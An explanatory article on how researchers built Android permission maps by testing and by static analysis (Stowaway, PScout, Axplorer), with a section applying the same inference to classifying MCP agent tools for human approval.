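# Mapping Android app code to permissions, and what it teaches about labelling AI agent tools from their code

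## Android permissions, agent tools and the inference they share

Permission analysis is a software security method for determining from an Android app's code which permissions the app needs. A permission is a named right, such as READ_CONTACTS, that an app must hold before Android performs certain operations for it. Developers list the permissions they want, and the analysis compares that list with what the code can do. Researchers have built tools for this since 2011, and the two best known are Stowaway, from the University of California, Berkeley, and PScout, from the University of Toronto.

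A similar inference has come up more recently for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions. An agent acts through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox or a database. Some tool calls should wait for a person's approval, and one proposal is to decide which ones by reading each tool's code. This proposal is new, but researchers have already measured errors in the older Android work.

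### How an app gets its permissions

An Android app ships as a compressed package containing a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app requests, one per line. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2022) reproduces a sample of WhatsApp's manifest, including the lines for CAMERA, INTERNET and READ_PHONE_STATE.

Android sorts permissions by the harm they could do. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011), the paper that introduced Stowaway, reports 134 permissions in Android 2.2, at three protection levels. Normal permissions, such as SET_WALLPAPER, guard operations that can annoy users but not harm them. Dangerous permissions, such as READ_CONTACTS, guard operations that can cost money or expose private data. Signature/system permissions guard the most powerful operations, such as deleting application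 packages. Android grants these only to apps that carry the manufacturer's signature or, in some cases, sit in a special system folder, and it ignores requests from other apps. In practice, only apps that came with the phone can hold them.

In Android's early years, users decided on an app's permissions once, at installation. According to Au, Zhou and colleagues (2011) in *A Look at SmartPhone Permission Models*, Android granted normal permissions without asking and showed the dangerous ones in a prompt, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. The researchers also noted that the prompt told users which permissions the developer believed the app needed, but not which ones it used.

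Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have requested dangerous permissions while running instead of at installation. The user can refuse a permission and keep the app, or grant it and revoke it later. Solanki and colleagues describe this as a change from "all-or-none access" to "user-chosen dangerous resource access". An app must still declare a permission in its manifest before it can request it. Felt and colleagues worked under the older rules, where every superfluous permission took effect as soon as the user accepted the installation.

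### Where Android checks permissions

To predict which permissions an app needs, an analyst has to know where Android checks for them. These checks are hard to find within the framework, the Android libraries and system services that implement the calls apps can make.

To read or change the phone's shared state, an app calls a public method in a library that runs inside the app's own process. That method passes the request to a stub, a hidden part of the same library, which sends it to a system process, where a service carries it out. For example, when an app reads the clipboard with `ClipboardManager.getText()`, the system service `ClipboardService` handles the request.

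The permission check, where Android's own code tests whether the calling app holds a permission, has to come after the request has crossed into the system process. The library runs with the app's own rights, so an app could bypass any check there by using the stub directly. Felt and colleagues found no central policy for these checks. Android has a single mechanism for checking permissions, but code throughout the framework invokes it, and a call is protected only if someone put a check in the right place.

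A few permissions do not use that mechanism. When a user installs an app with INTERNET, WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE or BLUETOOTH, Android assigns the app to a Linux user group, and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) controls access to the sockets and files. A search of the framework for permission checks will therefore miss these permissions. Permissions also apply to native code, which runs outside Android's Java virtual machine, because the kernel controls its access to sockets and files and the code has to go through Java methods to reach the system services.

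Apps also encounter permission requirements outside ordinary method calls. A Content Provider is a component that stores data, such as the contacts list, and answers queries from apps. It can require separate permissions for reading and writing, set extra requirements for particular paths within its data, and run further checks in its own code.

An Intent is a message that apps and the system send one another, for instance to announce that the network connection has changed. Android delivers some system Intents only to apps with the right permission, and restricts which apps may send Intents that look like its own.

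### Comparing what an app needs with what it declares

The comparison needs a permission map and the set of framework calls the app makes. A permission map is a table that lists the permissions each framework call may need. Researchers usually find the app's calls by static analysis, which means working out what a program can do by reading its code without running it.

Write C for the set of calls the app can make, counting provider queries and Intents among them. For each call c in C, the map gives M(c), the set of permissions that c may need. The app as a whole needs R, the union of those sets, and its manifest declares a set D:

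R = the union of M(c) over every call c in C

over-privilege = D − R (declared, but no call needs it)

under-declaration = R − D (needed, but not declared)

Over-privilege matters because an attacker who takes over the app gains permissions the app didn't need. Under-declaration matters sooner, because the call fails the permission check and the feature breaks. Both are easy to compute once M and C are known, but M and C both take work to obtain. M was initially missing because Android's documentation gave permissions for only a small fraction of the calls that need one.

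The word "may" in the definition of M matters because some calls need different permissions depending on their arguments. For example, a query to a Content Provider can need one permission for one path and an additional one for another. A map that lists both permissions is correct about the call but can overstate what an app needs if the app only uses the first path.

For example, a birthday app queries the contacts list (which needs READ_CONTACTS), sends a greeting by text message (SEND_SMS) and sets a festive wallpaper (SET_WALLPAPER). Its developer has declared those three permissions and also WRITE_CONTACTS, perhaps left over from a feature that never shipped. With a correct map, D − R contains only WRITE_CONTACTS, which the app doesn't need, and R − D is empty.

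Now damage the map in two ways, one at a time.

| Map | R | D − R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | READ_CONTACTS, SEND_SMS, SET_WALLPAPER | WRITE_CONTACTS | Finds the real excess |
| SEND_SMS deleted from the text-message call | READ_CONTACTS, SET_WALLPAPER | WRITE_CONTACTS, SEND_SMS | Adds a false warning |
| WRITE_CONTACTS wrongly added to the contacts query | All four | Empty | Hides the real excess |

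The deletion creates a missing entry, where the map omits a permission that a call needs. The analysis then gives a false warning by reporting SEND_SMS as unnecessary when the app needs it. A developer who believes the report and removes the line will find that the greetings no longer go out. The addition creates a false entry, where the map lists a permission for a call that never needs it. The analysis then reports no problem, and the app keeps an unneeded permission to alter the user's contacts.

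Each error can also affect the check for permissions that an app needs but doesn't declare. If the developer had forgotten to declare SEND_SMS, the missing entry would have hidden the omission. The false entry would have caused WRITE_CONTACTS to be reported as missing if the developer hadn't declared it, even though the app doesn't need it.

Mistakes about C have the same two effects. If the analysis misses a call, for example because the app makes it by reflection (through a name computed while the program runs), the call's permissions drop out of R, just as they do with a missing entry. If the analysis counts a call in code that never runs, R grows and can hide an excess. An analyst who is unsure can over-approximate, which means including everything that might happen and, as a result, some things that cannot. In the search for over-privilege, this reduces false warnings but can hide more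 excess permissions.

Many errors in the map also leave the union unchanged. If the birthday app sent reminders through a second text-message call whose entry was intact, deleting the first entry would change nothing, since SEND_SMS would still be in R. So the share of wrong entries in a map doesn't directly determine the share of wrong verdicts about apps. Hundreds of missing entries for obscure calls may cause few wrong verdicts, while one missing entry for a popular call can cause wrong verdicts about many apps.

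### Agent tools and consequence classes

Many AI agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic published it in November 2024. There were more than 10,000 public MCP servers by December 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited in *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT.

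A server lists its tools, giving each a name, a schema for the arguments and usually a description in plain language. The client, the program that connects the model to the servers, fetches this list. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call. The exchange does not include the code behind the tool.

The current specification dates from July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), its page on tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Somebody still has to decide which operations are sensitive. Developers who build autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and tend to rely on sandboxing, which confines what the agent can reach, rather than take the cautious option of asking about every operation.

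A client can ask for approval less often if it sorts tools into consequence classes, which are tiers based on what a tool's calls can do. A simple scheme has three classes: read only, reversible change, and irreversible or outward-facing action. Searching a mailbox is read only, adding a label to a message is a reversible change, and sending a message is an outward-facing action that no one can reliably take back. The client can then run read-only tools without asking, keep a record of reversible changes, and hold irreversible or outward-facing actions until a person approves them.

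Android's protection levels work in much the same way. Android grants normal permissions silently and asks the user about dangerous ones. Its designers assigned a level to each of a hundred or so permissions, but an agent's tools come from many unrelated authors, and no one has sorted them in advance.

Inferring a tool's class from its code would fill that gap. An analyst would need a map from calls to their consequences and a way to find which calls the tool can make. The tool's class would then be the highest class among those calls. For example, a file-cleaning tool that lists a folder before deleting its contents would be classed as a deletion tool. The Android analysis takes a union of permissions where this one takes a maximum, but M and C serve the same purposes in both. A missing map entry can raise a false warning in the Android analysis, whereas here it can cause a tool that deletes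 files to be labelled read only.

A fixed class for each tool leaves out how the tool's risk depends on what else the agent has. In a March blog post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. Theft becomes possible when the agent has private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a channel to the outside.

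### What a tool's author declares

MCP already has a counterpart to the manifest. A tool's author can attach annotations, which include an optional display title and four true-or-false hints about the tool's behaviour. The protocol added annotations in its March 2025 revision, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes in the July revision, shows none to them. The definitions and defaults below come from Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference for the standard's Python library. The client responses are examples from the March blog post.

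| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds | true | Warn before running it |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
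| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

The second and third hints mean something only when `readOnlyHint` is false. A client that follows the pessimistic defaults has to assume that a tool without annotations changes things, may destroy them, cannot safely repeat a call and reaches the outside world. Authors have a reason to declare what their code does under both systems, because an Android app that declares nothing gets no permissions and an MCP tool that declares nothing should get more confirmation prompts. According to Model Context Protocol, however, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

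The hints only partly match consequence classes. `destructiveHint` separates destructive changes from additive ones, rather than irreversible changes from reversible ones. An email tool only adds a message, so its author could fairly set the hint to false, even though a sent email can't be unsent. To catch that case, a client would have to combine a false `readOnlyHint` with a true `openWorldHint`. A Model Context Protocol interest group is assessing whether the four hints serve authors well enough.

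Trust is the larger difficulty. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) library reference adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of annotations it cannot trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the March post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

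If an Android developer leaves a needed permission out of the manifest, the app fails at the permission check. But a server's file-deleting tool can still delete files when its author marks it as read only, because the protocol doesn't enforce annotations. So for agent tools, the main difference to compute is R − D, what the code can do beyond what the author has declared.

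## Building the map by running the framework: Stowaway

Android 2.2 came without a usable permission map, so Felt and colleagues had to make one before they could compare anything. They ran the framework's methods on a modified copy of Android and recorded which permissions the system checked each time. This suits a system with no central policy because the tester doesn't have to know where the checks are, though triggering them took most of the effort.

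### Logging checks and generating calls

Felt and colleagues changed Android's permission-checking mechanism to log every check, then used tests to call the library's methods. Apps can use reflection to reach the library's hidden and private methods, including the stubs, so the tests had to cover those as well as the public methods, a total of 16,732 methods in 1,665 classes. The researchers left out methods that exist only inside the system process, since no app can call them.

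For the first round they used Randoop, a program that automatically writes and runs tests for Java code. *Feedback-directed Random Test Generation* (Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues, 2007) presented it as a tool for finding bugs in software libraries. It also suits permission testing, which requires calling many methods with arguments they will accept.

Most methods take objects as arguments, and a tester has to get those objects from somewhere. `AccountManager.getPassword()`, for instance, takes an `Account` object. Randoop gets its objects from its own earlier calls. It begins with a pool of simple values, such as 0, 1 and `true`, and repeats four steps:

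1. Pick a method at random.
2. For each argument, choose a simple value or an object that an earlier sequence of calls returned.
3. Join those earlier sequences and the new call into one longer sequence, and run it unless it duplicates an old one.
4. If the run finishes without an exception (Java's signal that something has gone wrong), keep the sequence, so that later ones can use its results.

Once a sequence that creates an `Account` has run successfully, Randoop can use that `Account` to test `getPassword()`. Pacheco and colleagues explain the last step with the example that if a program rejects the square root of −1, there is no point in taking the logarithm of the result.

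Felt and colleagues adapted Randoop to run as an Android app and to log each method it called. The two logs together gave a first draft of the map. If a check for READ_CONTACTS appeared while a method was running, that method probably needed READ_CONTACTS.

Randoop ran 60% of the methods. Many of the rest needed an object that it didn't have, because the framework is too large to test all its interdependent classes at once. The researchers therefore tested related classes together, such as `Account` and `AccountManager`. Other objects come only from a call with one exact argument. For example, an app gets a `WifiManager` by passing "wifi" to `getSystemService()`. A random search is unlikely to guess such constants, so the researchers added them by hand. They found no general solution for methods that expect a memory address holding particular data.

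The order of calls was another obstacle. Some methods work only after the app has called certain others, but Randoop chains calls only to obtain arguments. Many methods that rely on native code also crashed when called out of order, and each crash ended the test run.

### Editing and confirming the tests

No one could repair Randoop's sequences by hand, so the researchers wrote a second generator. It takes a list of methods and produces at least one test for each, using every combination of the argument values it has, and null where it has none. It doesn't run the tests, so a person could fix a failing test by reordering the calls, setting up what the method expected or supplying a better argument. This took more human effort than Randoop but much less than writing the tests from scratch.

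The draft map still had errors. Some methods return before the work they start is finished, so a permission check may appear in the log after the next method has begun. If the check is attributed to that next method, the map gains a false entry for it and lacks an entry for the method that caused the check. Other methods checked a permission only for certain arguments, or only after certain earlier calls, so their checks appeared in some runs but not others.

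In a third round, the researchers varied the order and arguments of the tests by hand to learn what each check depended on. For calls that looked asynchronous or sensitive to order, they also tested related methods in the same class that had shown no check so far. They ran every test with and without the permissions it seemed to need. If a call fails with a security exception when the app lacks a permission and succeeds when the app holds it, the permission matters to that call, which confirms what the log showed.

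Reruns of this kind can also show how two permissions combine. Suppose the log links a call to permissions A and B:

| App holds | Call needs both | Call accepts either | Call needs only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| A and B | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Permission names are a poor guide to which permissions include others. WRITE_CONTACTS does not include the right to read contacts, and BLUETOOTH_ADMIN does not include BLUETOOTH. Felt and colleagues found only one pair in which the stronger permission can replace the weaker: methods that accept ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION also accept ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION. An exception is `TelephonyManager.listen()`, which accepts the coarse permission or READ_PHONE_STATE but not the fine one. The researchers thought this might be a bug.

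A map that only lists permissions for each call can't represent a rule that either of two permissions is enough. If the map lists both and the analysis treats both as required, an app that holds only one will seem to lack a permission it needs.

Dawoud and Bugiel (2021), in *Bringing Balance to the Force*, which introduced the later testing tool DYNAMO, write that Stowaway detects only the first permission checked during a call and ignores any others required with it or accepted instead of it. This is hard to reconcile with the reruns, whose stated purposes included finding calls with several permissions or interchangeable ones. The criticism would apply to a map made from the first failure alone. They also write that Stowaway had trouble separating real checks from noise in its log, which is closer to what Felt and colleagues reported about asynchronous calls.

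### Content Providers, Intents and the internet

For Content Providers, the researchers wrote an app that tried to query, insert, update and delete data at each address they knew of. They took the addresses from Android's package of provider classes and added others found during the rest of the testing. The app began with no permissions. When an operation failed with a security exception, they recorded the permission it required, granted it and tried again until the exceptions stopped, which gave the smallest set of permissions for that operation. They also read the permissions that the providers declare in their manifests. Of 62 providers, 18 required no permission for any of the four operations, and all 18 belonged to Android's media storage.

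Intents were harder to list because the documentation had no complete catalogue of the system's messages. The researchers searched the public library for strings that could be Intent names, then built a pair of apps to send and receive messages with those names. To trigger the system's own broadcasts, they sent texts, made phone calls, and connected and disconnected WiFi and Bluetooth. For each message, they noted whether the system checked a permission and whether the message arrived. They found 23 broadcasts that an app needs a permission to receive, 14 of them protected by a Bluetooth permission. They also found 6 that an app needs a permission to send and 62 that only the system can send.

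Internet access needed a different approach, because the Linux kernel enforces the INTERNET permission and an app can open a connection through general Java packages. The researchers searched the documentation and the web for methods that might go online, and tested whether each one needed INTERNET. The map would have missed any such method they didn't list. It has no entry for WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE, which the kernel also enforces, because almost any file operation might use the memory card. Stowaway instead checks the app's code for signs that the app needs the permission.

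### How much of the framework the tests reached

By the end of the second round, the tests had covered 85% of the framework's methods. Felt and colleagues counted a method as covered if they had run it at least once without an exception, but they didn't measure how many of its branches had run. A method could therefore count as covered even if the tests never reached a branch that checks a permission.

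The remaining 15% is roughly 2,500 methods. About a third of these are native methods, written in C or C++, which often take a memory address as a number and crash the app if it is wrong. The researchers also chose not to write further tests for classes in any package where Randoop had triggered no checks.

That was a sensible way to save labour, but Randoop probably found nothing in some packages because it had failed to build the right objects, and those packages needed the second generator most.

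The same decision affects the paper's most impressive coverage figure, close to 100% of the methods in classes with at least one permission check. A class counts as having a check only if a test found one. So the figure shows that the researchers tested a class thoroughly once they had found a check in it, but it doesn't measure how many protected classes they missed.

### The map and the official documentation

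The finished map contained 1,259 calls with permission checks. Of these, 816 belong to the ordinary classes of the framework, 428 are stubs, and 15 come from additions that a phone manufacturer had made. Leaving out the manufacturer's additions, that is about 7.4% of the 16,732 methods. (The paper prints 6.45%, which doesn't match its own totals.)

Android's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 methods. The researchers describe their map as a sixteen-fold improvement, which slightly overstates the gain because the map includes stubs that Google did not intend outside developers to use. Without the stubs, the map still covers about ten times as many methods as the documentation. The documentation also mentioned permissions in the descriptions of several classes, but didn't make clear which methods needed them. This was little help to developers, because the share of methods that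 need a permission varies widely between classes.

Six of the 78 documented requirements disagreed with the tests:

- One method was supposed to need MANAGE_ACCOUNTS, a dangerous permission, but worked with GET_ACCOUNTS, a normal one.
- One was supposed to need BLUETOOTH but needed BLUETOOTH_ADMIN.
- One was supposed to need ACCESS_COARSE_UPDATES, which does not exist. Five of the 900 apps in the researchers' main sample requested it anyway.
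- One needed two permissions where the documentation gave one.
- Two accepted either of two permissions where the documentation gave one.

Felt and colleagues could not tell whether the documentation or the code was wrong in these cases. Testing reveals the rule a system enforces, which may differ from the one its designers intended. If Google meant to protect that first method with MANAGE_ACCOUNTS, then the map is accurate and Android had a security hole.

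### Why a missing check proves little

For a given call c, let T(c) be the permissions that the system checked during the runs the testers tried. The true entry, M(c), covers every possible run: all arguments, all orders of calls and all states of the phone. As long as the testers credit each check to the right call,

T(c) ⊆ M(c)

One run can show that a permission belongs in M(c), but no practical number of runs can rule one out, because the next run might take a path that the others missed. Most errors in a map built by testing are therefore missing entries, which lead to false warnings about apps.

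An execution proves that a permission check took place, but it takes careful work to show which call caused it. Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *PScout*, therefore go slightly too far when they say that Stowaway cannot have false entries because each one comes from an execution. Still, some outside evidence suggests that Felt and colleagues did that work well. Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework*, built their own map of Android 2.2 from its code and compared it with Stowaway's for 671 methods. Their map included every permission that Stowaway listed for those methods. If Felt and colleagues had often credited checks to the wrong calls, some of Stowaway's entries should have had no matching path in the code.

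The comparison also turned up possible gaps in the map built from tests. The two maps agreed exactly on 552 methods, and for the other 119 the code-based map listed at least one extra permission. Some of these extra permissions came from real checks that the tests had never triggered. `CallerInfo.getCallerId()` needs READ_PHONE_STATE only if the phone number passed to it is the voicemail number. `MountService.shutdown()` checks MOUNT_UNMOUNT_FILESYSTEMS only when a storage card is present, not mounted, and shared with a computer over USB. A tester who knew about either condition could write the test in minutes, but couldn't learn about the condition from the log.

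Bartel and colleagues attribute some of the 119 to their own method, which also analyses code irrelevant to the call, so not all of them are Stowaway's omissions. Their count also excludes methods for which the tests had found no permission, because they started from the methods in Stowaway's map. *Bamboo* (2025), a paper on finding permission mappings with a language model, identifies rare and untested paths as the general weakness of maps built by running code.

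Felt and colleagues found other gaps themselves when they examined a sample of apps by hand. Two apps ran a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, that required a permission. For example, `logcat` requires the READ_LOGS permission. A third app displayed a web page that asked for the phone's location. The map had no entries for either route, so Stowaway gave all three apps a false warning. The researchers wrote tests for both routes and added the routes to the map.

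Fifteen of Android's 134 permissions never appeared in any test, and "Android Permissions Demystified" searched the source code for each one before calling it unused. One was BRICK, which security writers had often cited as especially alarming, but which occurs only in code that never runs. Another had no use in standard Android, but HTC and Samsung used it in classes they had added for 4G. A search like this works for a whole permission because its name either appears in the code or doesn't. It can't show whether a particular method ever leads to a permission check, which requires tracing the paths between them.

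### Starting again for each version

The map describes Android 2.2 only. A new version can add methods, change their arguments or move a check, so the tests have to be run again, and they rely partly on hand-written constants, orderings and preconditions. Au and colleagues wanted to compare four versions of Android and judged it infeasible to repeat this work for each. They also objected that if testers adjust the tool a little for every version, some of the differences between the maps will come from the adjustments rather than from Android.

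Later changes to Android added to the difficulty. Dawoud and Bugiel point to SELinux, another layer of access control that Android fully enforced from version 5.0, and to the run-time permission requests of version 6.0. Felt and colleagues put Stowaway and its map on a public website in 2011, but according to Solanki and colleagues, neither the source code nor the map is still available.

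## Building the map by reading the framework's code: PScout and its successors

Au and colleagues avoided this repeated work by analysing the framework's compiled code instead of running it. Their tool, PScout, finds the permission checks in the code and traces them back to the calls that can lead to them. It depends only on features that all versions of Android share, so they could apply it unchanged to four versions, from 2.2 to 4.0.

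Reading code tends to produce the opposite error from testing, because a static analysis has to allow for every run that looks possible. PScout lists a permission for a call if any path through the code seems to connect that call to a check. Write S(c) for the permissions that a static analysis lists for a call c. If the testers credit every check to the right call and the analysts overlook no path, the true entry lies between the two results:

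T(c) ⊆ M(c) ⊆ S(c)

Any permission in S(c) but not in M(c) is a false entry. In *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface*, Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2012) concluded that if testing and static analysis produce the same list of permissions for an app, the list must be exact. In 2014, Bartel and colleagues weakened this claim, saying that agreement strongly suggests a correct list, but that a static analysis may fail to model some peculiarity of Android and so miss a check that the tests also missed.

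### Finding the permission checks

PScout starts by finding the permission checks, which come in three forms. The simplest is a call to `checkPermission`, which takes the permission's name as a string. PScout searches the framework for these names and traces where each one is used. The code passes most of them directly to `checkPermission` or a method that wraps it. A few appear elsewhere, for example in code that sets an internal flag. Au and colleagues reviewed those cases by hand and found no permission checks.

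Intents need more work because the permission requirement can be in a manifest or in the code that sends or receives the Intent. The sender and receiver can each name a permission that the other must hold. PScout collects these requirements into a table that links Intent names to permissions. It then treats every place where the framework sends a listed Intent, or registers to receive one, as a permission check.

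PScout builds a similar table for Content Providers from their addresses. Most requirements come from manifests, but some providers also check permissions in their own code. To find these checks, PScout searches backwards from known checks to the methods that give access to a provider. It then counts any place where the framework passes a protected address to such a method as a check. Since new checks can lead to others, PScout repeats its analysis until it finds no more.

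In Android 4.0 this produced 286 explicit checks, 50 operations on Intents and 1,417 operations on Content Providers. A tool that searched only for `checkPermission` would have started from just the explicit checks, about a sixth of the total.

PScout covers only permissions that ordinary apps can hold, between 75 and 79 depending on the Android version. Native code checks four of these, and Au and colleagues traced them by hand. PScout doesn't capture the checks in the Linux kernel.

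### Connecting the methods

PScout next builds a call graph, a diagram of which methods can call which others. This is difficult because of virtual calls, whose targets depend on the object that receives the call. For example, if a variable can hold any kind of `Context` object, a call to its `checkPermission` method may run different code for each kind.

Class hierarchy analysis handles this by looking only at the variable's declared type. If that type is a class, the call may go to that class or any of its subclasses. If it is an interface (a list of methods that a class promises to provide), the call may go to any class that implements it. If a subclass doesn't define the method, the call goes to the version in its nearest ancestor that does. This is quick because the analysis doesn't have to work out which objects the program creates, but it can add many edges that no run follows.

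Calls between processes would make this much worse. They all pass through Binder, Android's mechanism for calling methods in another process, so a simple analysis would connect every call to every service. Android generates most of its stubs from files that describe each service's methods. PScout reads these files and connects each stub method directly to the service method it stands for.

Services also send messages to handlers, which are objects that process requests later or on another thread. PScout identifies the class of each sender's handler. Many handlers use a number in the message to select a function from a table, so PScout searches the sending method for the numbers it can send and keeps only the matching edges. The finished graph for Android 4.0 had about 2.2 million edges.

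### Searching backwards from the checks

PScout follows the edges backwards from each check and records the methods it reaches. It discards any path that never crosses a process boundary, because apps normally have to cross one to reach a protected resource.

The backward search also has to detect when a service stops acting for the app. Suppose an app calls one service, which then needs to call another whose permission the app doesn't hold. The first service can call `clearCallingIdentity`, do the work under the system's identity and then call `restoreCallingIdentity`. Any permission check in between tests the system's rights and always succeeds, so the app doesn't need the permission. The search therefore stops when it reaches a method called between those two points.

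The search also stops at Content Providers, where PScout records the provider's address and the permission as a new provider check. After reaching a documented call, PScout leaves out calls to the methods of that call's parent class, because many unrelated methods use the same generic parents.

Luo, in *Heap Memory Snapshot Assisted Program Analysis for Android Permission Specification*, examined PScout's code and found two further limits on its search, which goes back no more than five steps and stops at a method called `onTerribleFailure`. Luo attributes these limits to the huge number of paths in the graph. On Android 5.0, Luo found eight methods for which PScout had omitted a permission, and attributed some of the omissions to these limits. The extra edges in the graph should only add false entries to the map, but they had indirectly caused it to miss some permissions too.

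PScout took 33 hours to map Android 4.0 using a two-core desktop processor and 4 GB of memory. It spent nearly all of that time extracting information from the code, which it did twice. The remaining analysis took under half an hour.

PScout produced 17,218 mappings for Android 2.2, each pairing one call with one permission. Au and colleagues compare this with Stowaway's 1,259, but that is a count of calls, each of which may need several permissions. Only 467 of PScout's mappings were for documented calls. The other 97% were for undocumented calls, which matter less because only 53 of the 1,260 apps that Au and colleagues examined used any.

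### How one virtual call creates a false entry

Imagine that the framework has a call named `setReminder()`, which passes the reminder to a service that saves it. The service keeps a variable named `store`, declared as a `Store`, and `Store` has three subclasses:

```
setReminder()
  └─ ReminderService.setReminder()
       └─ store.save()
            ├─ CalendarStore.save()  → checks WRITE_CALENDAR
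            ├─ FileStore.save()      → no check
            └─ ContactStore.save()   → checks WRITE_CONTACTS
```

When the phone starts, the service puts a `CalendarStore` in the variable and never changes it. The correct entry for `setReminder()` is therefore WRITE_CALENDAR alone. Class hierarchy analysis considers only the declared type, `Store`, so it draws all three edges. A backward search from the check in `ContactStore.save()` then reaches `setReminder()`, and the map wrongly lists WRITE_CONTACTS for it as well.

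If the birthday app called `setReminder()`, this false entry would add WRITE_CONTACTS to R and hide the permission left over from the unshipped feature. If 200 other framework calls save data through the same variable, each of them gets the same false entry.

Luo gives an example from Android's screen magnification code. When the screen rotates, `ScreenMagnifier.handleOnRotationChanged` makes a virtual call that PScout connects to two classes. Only one of them ever receives the call, and the false path to the other adds WRITE_SETTINGS to the method's permissions. PScout listed more than nine permissions for the method, while Luo's analysis found three.

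### When the call graph explodes

Class hierarchy analysis can produce a useless map if it isn't adapted to Android. Bartel and colleagues ran the standard version from Soot, the Java analysis toolkit that PScout also uses, on Android 4.0.1. The analysis took more than a week. It assigned over 100 permissions each to 18,381 of the 50,029 methods that apps can call, and a single permission to only one method.

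Binder was a major cause. Every remote call goes through `transact()`, which passes a number to `onTransact()` in the receiving service, which uses it to select the method to run. The analysis didn't resolve the number or the receiving service, so it treated each remote call as if it could reach every method of every service and assigned it all their permissions.

Bartel and colleagues made three changes:

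- **Service redirection.** They rewrote the framework's bytecode so that a call to a service goes directly to the matching service method, bypassing Binder.
- **Service identity inversion.** They discarded permission checks that take place while a service is using its own identity. When they measured the effect, this changed the results for only two methods.
- **String analysis.** A call graph can show that a check takes place but not which permission it concerns. They traced the argument back to a permission name, through the calling methods if necessary, and succeeded in 1,502 of 1,516 cases.

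The analysis now took ten minutes, but it still assigned more than 65 permissions to each of 17,011 methods. Redirecting service calls had not changed how it handled ordinary virtual calls, which it still linked to every subclass.

To narrow those down, the researchers used Spark, a part of Soot that performs points-to analysis. Points-to analysis works out which objects each variable can refer to by following where the program creates and assigns them. In the reminder example, Spark would find that `store` only ever holds a `CalendarStore` and draw one edge instead of three.

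Spark failed at first for the opposite reason and discarded 96% of the methods. Android creates its services when the phone starts, in code that no app calls. An analysis that starts from the apps' calls misses that code, so it treats the variables that should hold services as empty and finds no targets for calls made through them. Bartel and colleagues had to add code that creates the services and puts them where the framework looks them up. They also had to create objects for the methods' arguments, much as the testers of Stowaway did.

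Spark took too long to analyse the classes that manage windows and draw the screen, so the researchers emptied those classes' methods, assuming that none of them leads to a permission check. If any of them does, the map omits that permission.

After these changes, the analysis took 11 hours and gave a far more plausible map. Of 43,427 methods, 471 needed one permission, 48 needed two, 10 needed three, and 3 needed more. PScout had listed five permissions for `exitKeyguardSecurely`, which unlocks the screen. Spark found only DISABLE_KEYGUARD, which matches the official documentation.

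Better handling of virtual calls doesn't remove every long permission list. In the 2012 report, Bartel and colleagues used Spark with special treatment for Binder, and their analysis still assigned 50 permissions to at least one method, although the median for protected methods was two. They explained that such methods depend heavily on context, and that developers reach them indirectly, in situations that need only a few of the permissions. Even an accurate call graph can't separate those situations, because each path may be real but belong to a different use.

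### Axplorer: starting from what apps can reach

In *On Demystifying the Android Application Framework*, Backes, Bugiel and colleagues (2016) searched in the other direction. Their tool, Axplorer, lists the framework's entry points and searches forward from each one to the permission checks. They defined an entry point as a public method of a framework class that apps can reach through a Binder interface. They didn't start from Android's documented library, because apps can bypass it. In Android 4.1.1, they found 2,583 entry points, of which 863 lead to a permission check.

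To resolve virtual calls, Axplorer infers the types each object can have at run time, using a more detailed points-to analysis than Spark's. This precision made the analysis slow. The first analysis of an Android version took between 14 and 126 hours on a server with 32 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, mostly to build the call graphs. To keep the work manageable, Axplorer analyses each service separately and combines the results later.

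The analysis tracks messages more closely than PScout does. For example, the `enable()` and `disable()` methods in Android's Bluetooth service both send a message to the same handler, and a code in the message determines which branch the handler runs. An analysis that ignores this code would treat `enable()` as able to trigger every branch in the handler, including the one that turns Bluetooth off, and would add the permissions for all of them.

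Axplorer works backwards from the point where the message is sent, through other methods if necessary, to find the message's code. It then follows only the branch for that code. This matters because 38% to 52% of protected entry points, depending on the framework version, send at least one message. Backes and colleagues fully resolved about 76% of the messages. The rest could leave gaps in the map if the analysis doesn't connect their senders to the right handlers.

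### Why 32,304 mappings became 1,012

For Android 4.1.1, Backes and colleagues report 1,012 mappings for entry points from their tool, Axplorer, while PScout has 32,304 for undocumented calls. The gap would be even larger if the two covered the same permissions, because Axplorer's total includes permissions that only system apps can hold and PScout's doesn't.

Much of the difference arises because PScout can list the same operation up to five times: in the manager class that developers normally use, the service, the interface between them, and the stub and proxy classes that carry the call. Duplicates don't account for all of it, though. Even if every operation appeared five times, removing the duplicates would leave about 6,500 mappings, over six times Axplorer's total.

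PScout also lists methods that apps cannot call. Some belong to the framework's internal state machines, and others are small access methods that the Java compiler generates. In PScout's map for Android 5.0, Luo counted 1,692 mappings for state-machine methods and another 12,368 for compiler-generated access methods and methods of inner classes.

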